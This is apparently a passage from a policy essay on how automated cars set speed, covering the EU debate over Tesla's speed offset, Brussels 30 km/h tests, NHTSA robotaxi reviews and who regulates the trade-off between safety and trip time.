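Cooper and Levy care more about whether policymakers can see a choice than about who makes it. They write about a trade-off between accuracy and speed, where "speed" means how fast the car's computers reach a decision, not how fast it drives. A car's cameras, radar and laser scanners may give conflicting readings about whether someone is ahead. Resolving the conflict takes time, during which the car keeps moving. It may be safer to keep checking a distant shape on an empty country road, but an extra half-second of checking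 on a busy street could be catastrophic.

The speed at which a car can drive safely depends partly on how quickly its software computes. In the earlier stopping example, a car with a half-second delay could stop for a pedestrian 15 m ahead from 41 km/h. If its software takes another half-second to make sure, the car can stop in time only from 33 km/h or less. A regulator who examined the planner's weights but not this delay could badly misjudge how dangerous a given speed is.

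In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, and the road safety agency mostly acts afterwards by ordering recalls. Cooper and Levy contrast this with medicines, which need approval before sale. They fear that if officials treat the trade-off as a technical detail, engineers will settle a question of public values in private. They want computer scientists to build tools that measure how long a car's sensors disagree and how the car resolves the disagreement. Regulators could use these tools to write standards before cars go on sale, and to find out after a crash whether the car had made a reasonable trade-off or had a bug.

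Cooper and Levy's main example is the Uber crash in Tempe, which they attribute largely to conflicting sensor data that the car failed to resolve. The NTSB's findings suggest putting more emphasis on the tracking software, which kept discarding Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions. More time to compute would therefore not by itself have revealed where she was heading. This supports their request for tools that distinguish the two kinds of failure, though such tools would still have to be built. They also accept that transparency alone doesn't make anyone accountable, since an official who can see the trade-off still needs the power to reject it.

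### Keeping up with traffic that speeds

The sharpest disagreement is over whether a car may exceed the posted limit when the traffic around it does, as often happens. *Written evidence submitted by the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents* (2022) reports that over half of car drivers exceed the limit on Britain's 30 mph roads, and that 11% drive at 35 mph or more.

The Law Commission of England and Wales included the question in a 2018 public consultation, which received 178 responses. Reed and colleagues reviewed the published answers. Some respondents argued that a car driving slower than everyone else frustrates other drivers, who then overtake dangerously, and that matching their speed would make the road safer. Others accepted only brief exceptions to the speed limit, lasting at most 5 or 10 seconds, such as to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrives. Nobody wanted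 cars to go much faster than the limit, and respondents did not support speeding just because a passenger asked.

Opponents replied that a car should never start a manoeuvre that requires speeding. They feared that any tolerance would become the new limit, and saw existing tolerances as an allowance for inaccurate speedometers, an excuse that doesn't apply to self-driving cars. Police rarely notice when a human driver slightly exceeds the limit, but an automated car records every time it does so, which puts it in an awkward legal position.

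Which side is right about safety depends on who else is on the road. Suppose traffic on the taxi's 50 km/h street is moving at 60. If the taxi stays at 50 and the driver behind doesn't brake at all, the cars collide at a relative speed of 10 km/h. If the taxi matches the traffic and a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, it hits them at 49 km/h, compared with 32 if it had been travelling at 50. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, that raises the pedestrian's risk of serious injury from about 19% to 50%, and the risk of death from 1% to nearly 10%. Frustrated overtaking would have to be very common to outweigh this added risk to pedestrians.

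The argument for keeping up with traffic is stronger on a motorway without pedestrians. On Wongpiromsarn's 65 mph highway, keeping up means driving at 80. If the risk of a fatal crash grows with the fourth power of the car's own speed, it is 2.3 times as high at 80 as at 65. Matching traffic is then safer only if driving slower than the other cars would more than double the risk at 65. That is possible, but the Australian studies of individual drivers give it little support, since they found a higher risk for faster cars. Reed and colleagues mention Goodall's finding that other vehicles hit automated cars from behind 4.8 times as often as they hit human-driven ones. Goodall linked this to where and when automated cars stop at junctions, so it is a reason for them to stop more predictably, not to speed.

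A car that matches the speed of surrounding traffic lets speeding drivers choose its weights, though they have no better claim to do so than the maker, the user or the state. If most cars on a road were automated and each matched the others, nothing would hold their speed down. On a single-lane road, a car that keeps to the limit imposes its own weights on the drivers behind it by slowing them down. RoSPA lists compliance with speed limits as one way automated cars could reduce casualties.

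### What 18 experts said about a cyclist

Experts on automated cars do not all think the cars should always obey the law. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry. (The text mentions seven countries, but the list of participants shows only the Netherlands, the United States, Britain and Israel.) The experts named thirteen kinds of reason that a car should consider, including safety, legality, fairness, comfort and emissions. One expert thought a car should match the speed of surrounding traffic when keeping to the speed limit would add risk, but should not copy drivers who ignore the rules at roundabouts.

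The experts then watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist travelling at half the car's speed. The passenger has an important meeting. The opposite lane is empty, but a solid double line forbids crossing into it. If the car had been driving at 50 km/h, every kilometre behind the cyclist would add 72 seconds to the trip.

Only one expert, the specialist in law, said outright that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should overtake, because following closely could distress the cyclist, annoy other drivers or lead the passenger to take over. Suryana and colleagues conclude that safety comes first, that obeying the law is the default, and that a car may break a rule for comfort or efficiency if it remains fully safe.

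This is weak evidence for a right to break traffic rules. The interviewers asked what would happen next, not what should happen, so many experts never said what should. The paper also describes one human-factors researcher as both believing in strict rule-following and supporting overtaking. The researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts and referrals, and included no regulators. They also asked the experts to rank the wishes of the passenger, the cyclist and the road policymaker, which bears on who should decide, but left those answers for later work.

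Even with the condition that a car remain "fully safe", somebody also has to decide how much extra risk 72 seconds is worth. Crossing into the opposite lane always adds some risk, and one of the experts pointed out that a car allowed no risk would never move.

### Dividing the decision

Each of these arguments is most convincing about a different part of the car's behaviour, so the decision could be split. The state has the best claim to set a minimum level of safety for people outside the car, because they have no other way to influence how it drives. It could specify behaviour instead of a weight, for example by requiring cars to pass a standard row of parked vans at 40 km/h or less, or it could cap the harm to each group of road users. The minimum would have to be the same in cheap and expensive cars. The legal specialist in the interviews made a similar point about safety features in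 general.

Above that floor, users could adjust the ride for comfort, asking for gentler braking, larger gaps or a slower speed, without putting strangers in more danger. Reed and colleagues would let automation adapt to its user, but only within the publicly chosen function, which users could not alter.

The maker is well placed to choose the default, since it has tested the car and most first-time passengers have not. Defaults matter because people may start a ride without looking at the settings. Lambert got his speeding ticket in Standard mode, not in one of the faster ones.

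Disclosure would let everyone else check these choices. For example, a maker could state that a mode passes the vans at 50 km/h instead of 40, which saves 5 seconds and adds 60 serious injuries per billion passes. Passengers could understand the difference in speed, and a city's auditor could test the estimates of time saved and injuries added.

The parts would overlap, because comfort settings also affect safety. The taxi has to brake at 1.4 m/s² to slow from 50 to 40 km/h in the 25 m before the vans. If a passenger had limited braking to 1 m/s² for a smoother ride, and the car didn't start braking earlier, it would reach the first van at 43 km/h. A regulator would therefore have to test the floor at the gentlest comfort setting as well as in the fastest driving mode.

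## What regulators let makers and drivers choose

European regulators spent most of 2026 arguing over how far above the speed limit a driver may set a Tesla to go. That driver supervises the car and pays any speeding fine. When a car has no driver to fine, authorities in the United States and Britain are still working out who is responsible for its speed.

### The Dutch approval

In the EU, a new driver assistance system needs a type approval, which a national authority issues after testing it. On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, issued a provisional approval for Tesla's FSD (Supervised). RDW says it examined the system for more than a year and a half on its test track and on public roads. EVWire reports that RDW's own testing took more than 3,000 hours and included over 1,000 test runs, and that RDW also used data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe with the system.

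The European version has none of the American driving modes, such as Hurry and Mad Max. Instead, according to Claims Journal (2026), it has a speed offset and "Contextual Max Speed", which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic around it. According to the Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), the offset lets the car go up to 50% above the limit it detects, or 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street. On Finnish motorways the car cannot exceed 120 km/h, the highest limit there. Below the maximum set by the offset, the car still adapts its speed to the situation.

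Traficom reports two reasons for having an offset. The first is that the car sometimes detects too low a limit and would otherwise drive too slowly. This reason is weak, because if the car reads an 80 km/h limit as 50, even a 50% offset gets it only to 75. The driver could press the accelerator instead, which corrects the one mistake without raising the speed on the next street. The second reason is Tesla's, the old argument that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers are speeding. Traficom points out that speeding is very common in Finland, and expects that it may be just as common with the system switched on.

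### Sweden's letter

On 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration wrote to the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, where the EU's 27 member states vote on exemptions of this kind. It warned that letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits" could undermine both the law and the safety benefits of automation. It wanted Tesla to remove the function and recommended a vote against the system if Tesla refused. A separate body, the Swedish Transport Agency, casts Sweden's vote, and in June it was still working out its position.

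Denmark and Estonia had by then accepted the Dutch approval for their own roads. An Estonian official told Reuters that speeding remained a concern but that the driver is ultimately responsible. Denmark's road authority also said that drivers are fully responsible for keeping to the limit.

Holding the driver responsible determines who pays the fine, but it does little to protect pedestrians. It slows the car only if the driver expects to be caught or worries about a crash, and a driver who has set the offset to 50% probably gives little weight to either risk.

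The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, sent its own letter on the same day. ETSC's director, Antonio Avenoso, objects in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) that the committee meets in private, although its vote will shape the rules for every carmaker. If the Commission authorises an exemption, it must start adapting the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects that to take about two years, after which any maker could use the technology. A decision about one company's offset could therefore become the European standard.

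### What the rules require

Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is legally a "driver control assistance system". ETSC's *Briefing* explains that such systems can control steering and speed together. UN Regulation No. 171 covers them, but Tesla's system does not fully comply with it, so the Dutch approval relies on Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, which allows exemptions for new technology. The applicant must show that the technology provides at least as much safety and environmental protection as the existing requirements.

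Tesla has to show that a car with the offset is at least as safe as one that follows the ordinary rule, but only if the offset needs an exemption. Traficom says Contextual Max Speed departs from current law because the car follows other traffic when it is unsure of the limit. It is more lenient about the offset, which it compares to cruise control, because drivers can already set cruise control above the limit. ETSC says the offset breaches UN and EU rules, and in September it asked the Commission and the member states to reject both functions.

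The EU's rules on intelligent speed assistance give the lenient reading some support. This equipment in new cars warns drivers when they exceed the limit, and the recitals on EUR-Lex describe it as a "best-effort driver assistance system to alert the driver". The driver can still go faster, so EU law already leaves the final choice of speed to the human.

But a driver who presses the accelerator or sets the cruise control picks a speed for one road, whereas an offset from the speed limit still applies when the limit changes. That is the best argument for treating the offset as part of how the system drives.

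The disagreement is older than Tesla's application. In September 2023, the task force drafting the UN regulation asked its parent body for guidance on speed assistance (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADAS*, 2023). According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a researcher from the European Commission presented evidence that roads with widely varying speeds have more crashes. He concluded that managing the speed of all vehicles works better than managing the speed of selected ones. France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the option he favoured. ETSC wanted systems that enforce the detected limit, and saw no justification for letting drivers set a higher speed.

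Both camps can cite the finding about variation in speed, because a car adds to that variation whether it keeps to 50 km/h among drivers doing 60 or does 75 where everyone else keeps to 50.

### Thirty-kilometre zones in Brussels

On 24 September, the Belgian road safety organisation johanna.be published *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), a test of the system on streets where pedestrians and cyclists are most at risk. The car exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h stretches tested in the Brussels region, and averaged 44 km/h in those cases. In 20 km/h residential zones, it exceeded the limit in 42% of cases.

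The car also showed its supervising driver the wrong speed limit in 90% of the 30 km/h zones, according to Landymore (2026) in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*. Often it recognised the 30 sign correctly and then displayed 50. It failed to show the 30 km/h limit in all six cycle streets tested, where Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists. It repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists there, and the driver had to stop some of the attempts.

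The organisation campaigns for road safety, and its percentages come from a limited set of streets in one region. It also reports that the Tesla was generally cautious and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them. This suggests that the car did not simply put a low weight on their safety. It seems to have used the wrong speed limit, and a planner working with a limit of 50 will drive at 44 without registering a violation.

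johanna.be cites the World Health Organization's figure that a car is almost six times as likely to kill a pedestrian it hits at 44 km/h as at 30. Hussain and colleagues' pooled curve gives a factor of less than four. Both figures understate the effect of driving speed, because they cover only pedestrians who are hit, and a slower car might not hit anyone. With the taxi's reaction time and brakes, a car doing 30 km/h travels about 9 m between a pedestrian stepping out and the car stopping. If the pedestrian is 15 m ahead, a car doing 44 km/h hits them at 18 km/h.

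A cap on the offset would not have prevented any of this. A car that mistakes a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h street can drive at 50 with no offset, and at 55 with a 10% offset, which is 83% above the real limit. The supervising driver is also a poor safeguard when the screen shows 50. Tesla's manual tells drivers not to rely solely on the system for speed limits, so a driver who believed the display would still have to pay the fine.

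### From 50% to 10%

Germany's position changed the negotiation. In a statement on 6 October, its transport ministry accepted speeds up to 10% above the limit, arguing that small excesses can sometimes make traffic flow more smoothly. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* that the ministry considered the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading and that Tesla offered to change it to "Tesla Assisted Driving".

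On 3 November, RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, including a cut in the maximum offset from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The offset now returns to zero each time the car starts. The other speed-related functions are also off by default (凤凰网, 2026, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*). RDW left the approval document unchanged because it judged that the changes would not harm the way the car drives. By mid-November, drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h (San Vicente, 2026, *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*).

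The return to zero may matter more than the cap. Before, a driver could choose 50% once and keep it for months. Now a driver who wants to speed has to select it on every trip, and anyone who never opens the menu gets what the car identifies as the legal limit. In North America, by contrast, Lambert's Tesla sped in Standard mode without being asked to.

The smaller offset does little for the two purposes that Traficom reported. A car that misreads 80 as 50 can now reach only 55 unless the driver presses the accelerator, and where traffic moves at 60 in a 50 zone, the offset makes up half the difference. It is now mostly a concession to the many drivers who like to go slightly over the limit.

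### What the two caps mean for risk

In the power model with an exponent of 4, a 10% rise in speed means 46% more fatal crashes, and a 50% rise means about five times as many. The exponential model, with Elvik and colleagues' coefficient of 0.08 for deaths, gives different answers on different roads:

| Speed limit | 10% over, power model | 10% over, exponential model | 50% over, power model | 50% over, exponential model |
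|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 5.1 times | 3.3 times |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 5.1 times | 7.4 times |
| 80 km/h | 1.5 times | 1.9 times | 5.1 times | 24.5 times |

For a 10% increase in speed, the models roughly agree in town. For a 50% increase, they differ by a factor of almost five on the 80 km/h road, which suggests that an increase this large is outside the range of the data. The studies behind both models followed changes of a few km/h in the average speed of traffic. None covered a single car doing 75 km/h among others doing 50, where the difference in speed is itself dangerous. The estimate of "about five times" is therefore best read as "several times".

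Both figures also apply only if the car drives at the ceiling the whole time. A driver who sets 10% but spends half the trip in queues adds much less than 46%.

In the stopping example, which does not depend on crash statistics, a car travelling at 55 km/h hit the pedestrian at 41 km/h, and one travelling at 75 km/h would hit them at 69 km/h. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, an adult's risk of death is about 4% at 41 km/h and slightly over 50% at 69 km/h.

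The caps can also be expressed as accident weights. If the speed limit is the best speed under some set of weights, then with an exponent of 4, a car that drives 10% over the limit behaves as if its accident weight were 38% lower, and one that drives 50% over as if it were 87% lower. By lowering the cap from 50% to 10%, the regulators greatly narrowed the range of weights a driver can choose, although they didn't mention weights and probably didn't calculate them.

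Whether a 10% offset meets Article 39's test depends on what it is compared with. The offset adds no fatal crashes compared with a human who would have driven at 55 anyway, which is the more realistic comparison for drivers who already speed. But for drivers who would have kept to 50 and turn the offset up because the menu offers it, the right comparison is a car that holds to the limit. Against that, the offset increases fatal crashes by up to 46%, which the system would have to make up for elsewhere, for example by braking sooner. Nobody has published how many such drivers there are.

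### The vote on 15 December

In June, Traficom forecast that the member states would vote in October. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported on 25 November that the meeting had moved to 15 December. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, described a vote on 15 December as only a possibility.

Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission was drafting a decision in early December, but wrote in a letter that all parties considered further technical changes necessary. Twelve countries had accepted the Dutch approval by then, most recently Italy. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

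France announced on 4 December that it would vote to authorise Tesla's assisted driving system at EU level. It had been among the strongest critics of the system's speed function and driver monitoring. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) says France asked for closer monitoring of the system on its roads. With Germany and France in favour, the population threshold is much easier to reach. If the committee rejects the system, the national approvals lapse after six months.

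### Robotaxis in American school zones

In the United States, a member of the public can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to look into a possible defect. On 23 September 2026, the agency received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted limit in active school zones, and on 9 October it opened a review. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 cars are involved, all Model Ys and Cybercabs from the 2026 model year. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. The file lists no crashes or injuries.

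Three videos are enough to raise the question, but they can't show how often the cars speed or why. A school-zone limit usually applies only at certain hours or while lights are flashing, so a robotaxi may miss it, just as the car in Brussels lost track of its 30 zones. Or the planner may have the correct limit but give it too little weight. These problems need different fixes, and telling them apart requires the car's logs. If NHTSA grants the petition, it opens an investigation and can demand those logs from Tesla. By law it must decide within 120 days of receiving the petition, by 21 January 2027, but it often takes longer.

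No supervisor chose a speed offset in Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla develops the software and runs the service, so however the cars drive near a school, the company either chose that behavior or made a mistake.

### Waymo and the posted limit

Waymo designs its robotaxis to keep to posted speed limits. This makes commercial sense because Waymo itself would face the fines and most of the crash claims. It also makes passengers' trips somewhat longer. On freeways, where Waymo opened rides to the public in November 2025, a car that keeps to the limit is often slower than the traffic around it.

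A car that keeps to the speed limit may still be driving too fast for the conditions. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph before the impact, and that the child had minor injuries. It estimated, using its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street beside a school at drop-off time.

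The car was going 17 mph, well below the usual limit of 25 mph near Californian schools. The investigators wanted to know whether that was slow enough with children about and parked cars blocking the view, a question that no speed limit covers. Waymo's comparison with a human driver does not answer it, because it compares only braking from 17 mph, and a careful driver might have passed the SUV at 10 mph.

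### Who gets the ticket when nobody drives

Until recently, police in California could do little when a driverless car broke a traffic rule. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and let it go because there was no driver to cite. Since 1 July 2026, a state law has allowed police to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must forward it to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours.

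The notice carries no fine, so a company that looks only at money gives it no weight in its cost function unless the department acts on it. The department can restrict or suspend a company's permit, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023, and losing a permit costs far more than speeding tickets. But the company has to guess how many notices would lead to that, so a small chance of having to close is harder to put into a formula than a cost of a few cents per kilometre.

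An ordinary fine would work well to deter a fleet from speeding. With the earlier odds of passing a camera and a fine of $50, a thousand taxis that each drive 300 km a day at 55 km/h in 50 km/h zones would get about 300 fines a day, or $15,000. That is 5 cents per kilometre, more than three times what the selfish car in the best-speed example gained by speeding. The tickets would also all go to one address, and it would be obvious that one piece of software had caused them.

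With driver assistance, the same fines go to hundreds of drivers supervising the system. The maker pays nothing, even if it chose the default speed or displayed the wrong limit, so the fines affect it only if angry owners stop paying for the system.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead describes how well the cars must drive. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles, aimed at making automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer overall. The government began gathering evidence for the statement in 2025 and has aimed to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

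A car's speed depends partly on whether it is compared with typical drivers or with careful and competent ones. Speeding is common in Britain, according to RoSPA's figures, so a car that copied typical drivers would often speed, whereas a careful and competent driver presumably would not. The careful-driver standard also gives makers less room to use better braking to shorten trips. If careful drivers cause 30% fewer deaths than average ones, the car that could drive at up to 59 km/h under the German commission's rule would have to stay below about 54. The 30% is invented, and nobody can apply the principles to a speed until they include a real figure or a set of tests in its place.

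The Act also makes a company responsible for how an authorised car drives itself, and gives the person in the driver's seat immunity from prosecution for how it drove. It is a crime for the company to withhold relevant safety information from the regulator. This is the closest any of these laws comes to making a company explain its choices, though the company does not automatically have to hand over a list of weights.

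### Comparing the tools

Regulators have at least seven ways to influence the trade that a car makes:

| Tool | What it moves | Who pays | Must anyone reveal the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, such as the 10% offset | No weight; it removes the fastest plans | Drivers and passengers, in time | No |
| Default, such as the return to zero | The balance between lateness and everything else, for people who leave the setting alone | Drivers who want more speed, in effort on each trip | No |
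| Behavioural standard, such as "careful and competent" | The accident weight, if the standard covers speed near pedestrians | The maker, and passengers in time | No, but the maker has to give evidence of how the car drives |
| Approval test | Whatever the test scenarios measure | The maker, in testing and delay | No; the authority sees results |
| Fine | The fine weight | The supervisor, or the operator of a driverless car where the law allows it | No |
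| Liability | The accident weight, for harm that the company has to pay for | The maker, the operator or an insurer | Only if a court orders it |
| Disclosure | None directly | The maker, in lost secrecy | Only if the rule asks for them |

A cap is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it doesn't affect the choice among speeds below it. A Tesla with its offset at zero may still pass the row of vans at 50 km/h when 40 would be better. A regulator who has a cap therefore still needs something that influences speeds below the limit. Liability does this by raising the cost of hitting someone at any speed, but it works only as far as victims can prove their case.

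Approval tests can cover those speeds if they include the right streets. The Brussels results suggest that the Dutch assessment either missed the problem in 30 km/h zones or left it for the supervisor to handle. In April, ETSC had asked RDW whether it had tested the system in any other member states. Each test also covers only the software version in use at the time, so the results may no longer hold after Tesla changes a weight in an update. That is why RDW had to assess even a change that made the cars slower.

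Disclosure is the least developed of the seven. ETSC asked RDW to publish the evidence that the system makes roads safer, and to separate any benefit from that of the automatic braking and lane-keeping that new European cars must have anyway. One study that Tesla has put online repeats fixed routes in six European cities and separates the results by weather and time of day. Tesla still publishes no comparison of speeds on the same road. The offset gives it an unusual chance to make one, because its cars have recorded some European owners driving with an offset of zero and others with 10% or more, often on the same streets. Owners who chose a higher offset are probably bolder in other ways, so the comparison would need the same caution as the Australian studies of individual drivers. It would still be the first direct evidence of what an extra 10% does when software is driving, and RDW could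 make publishing the comparison a condition of the approval.
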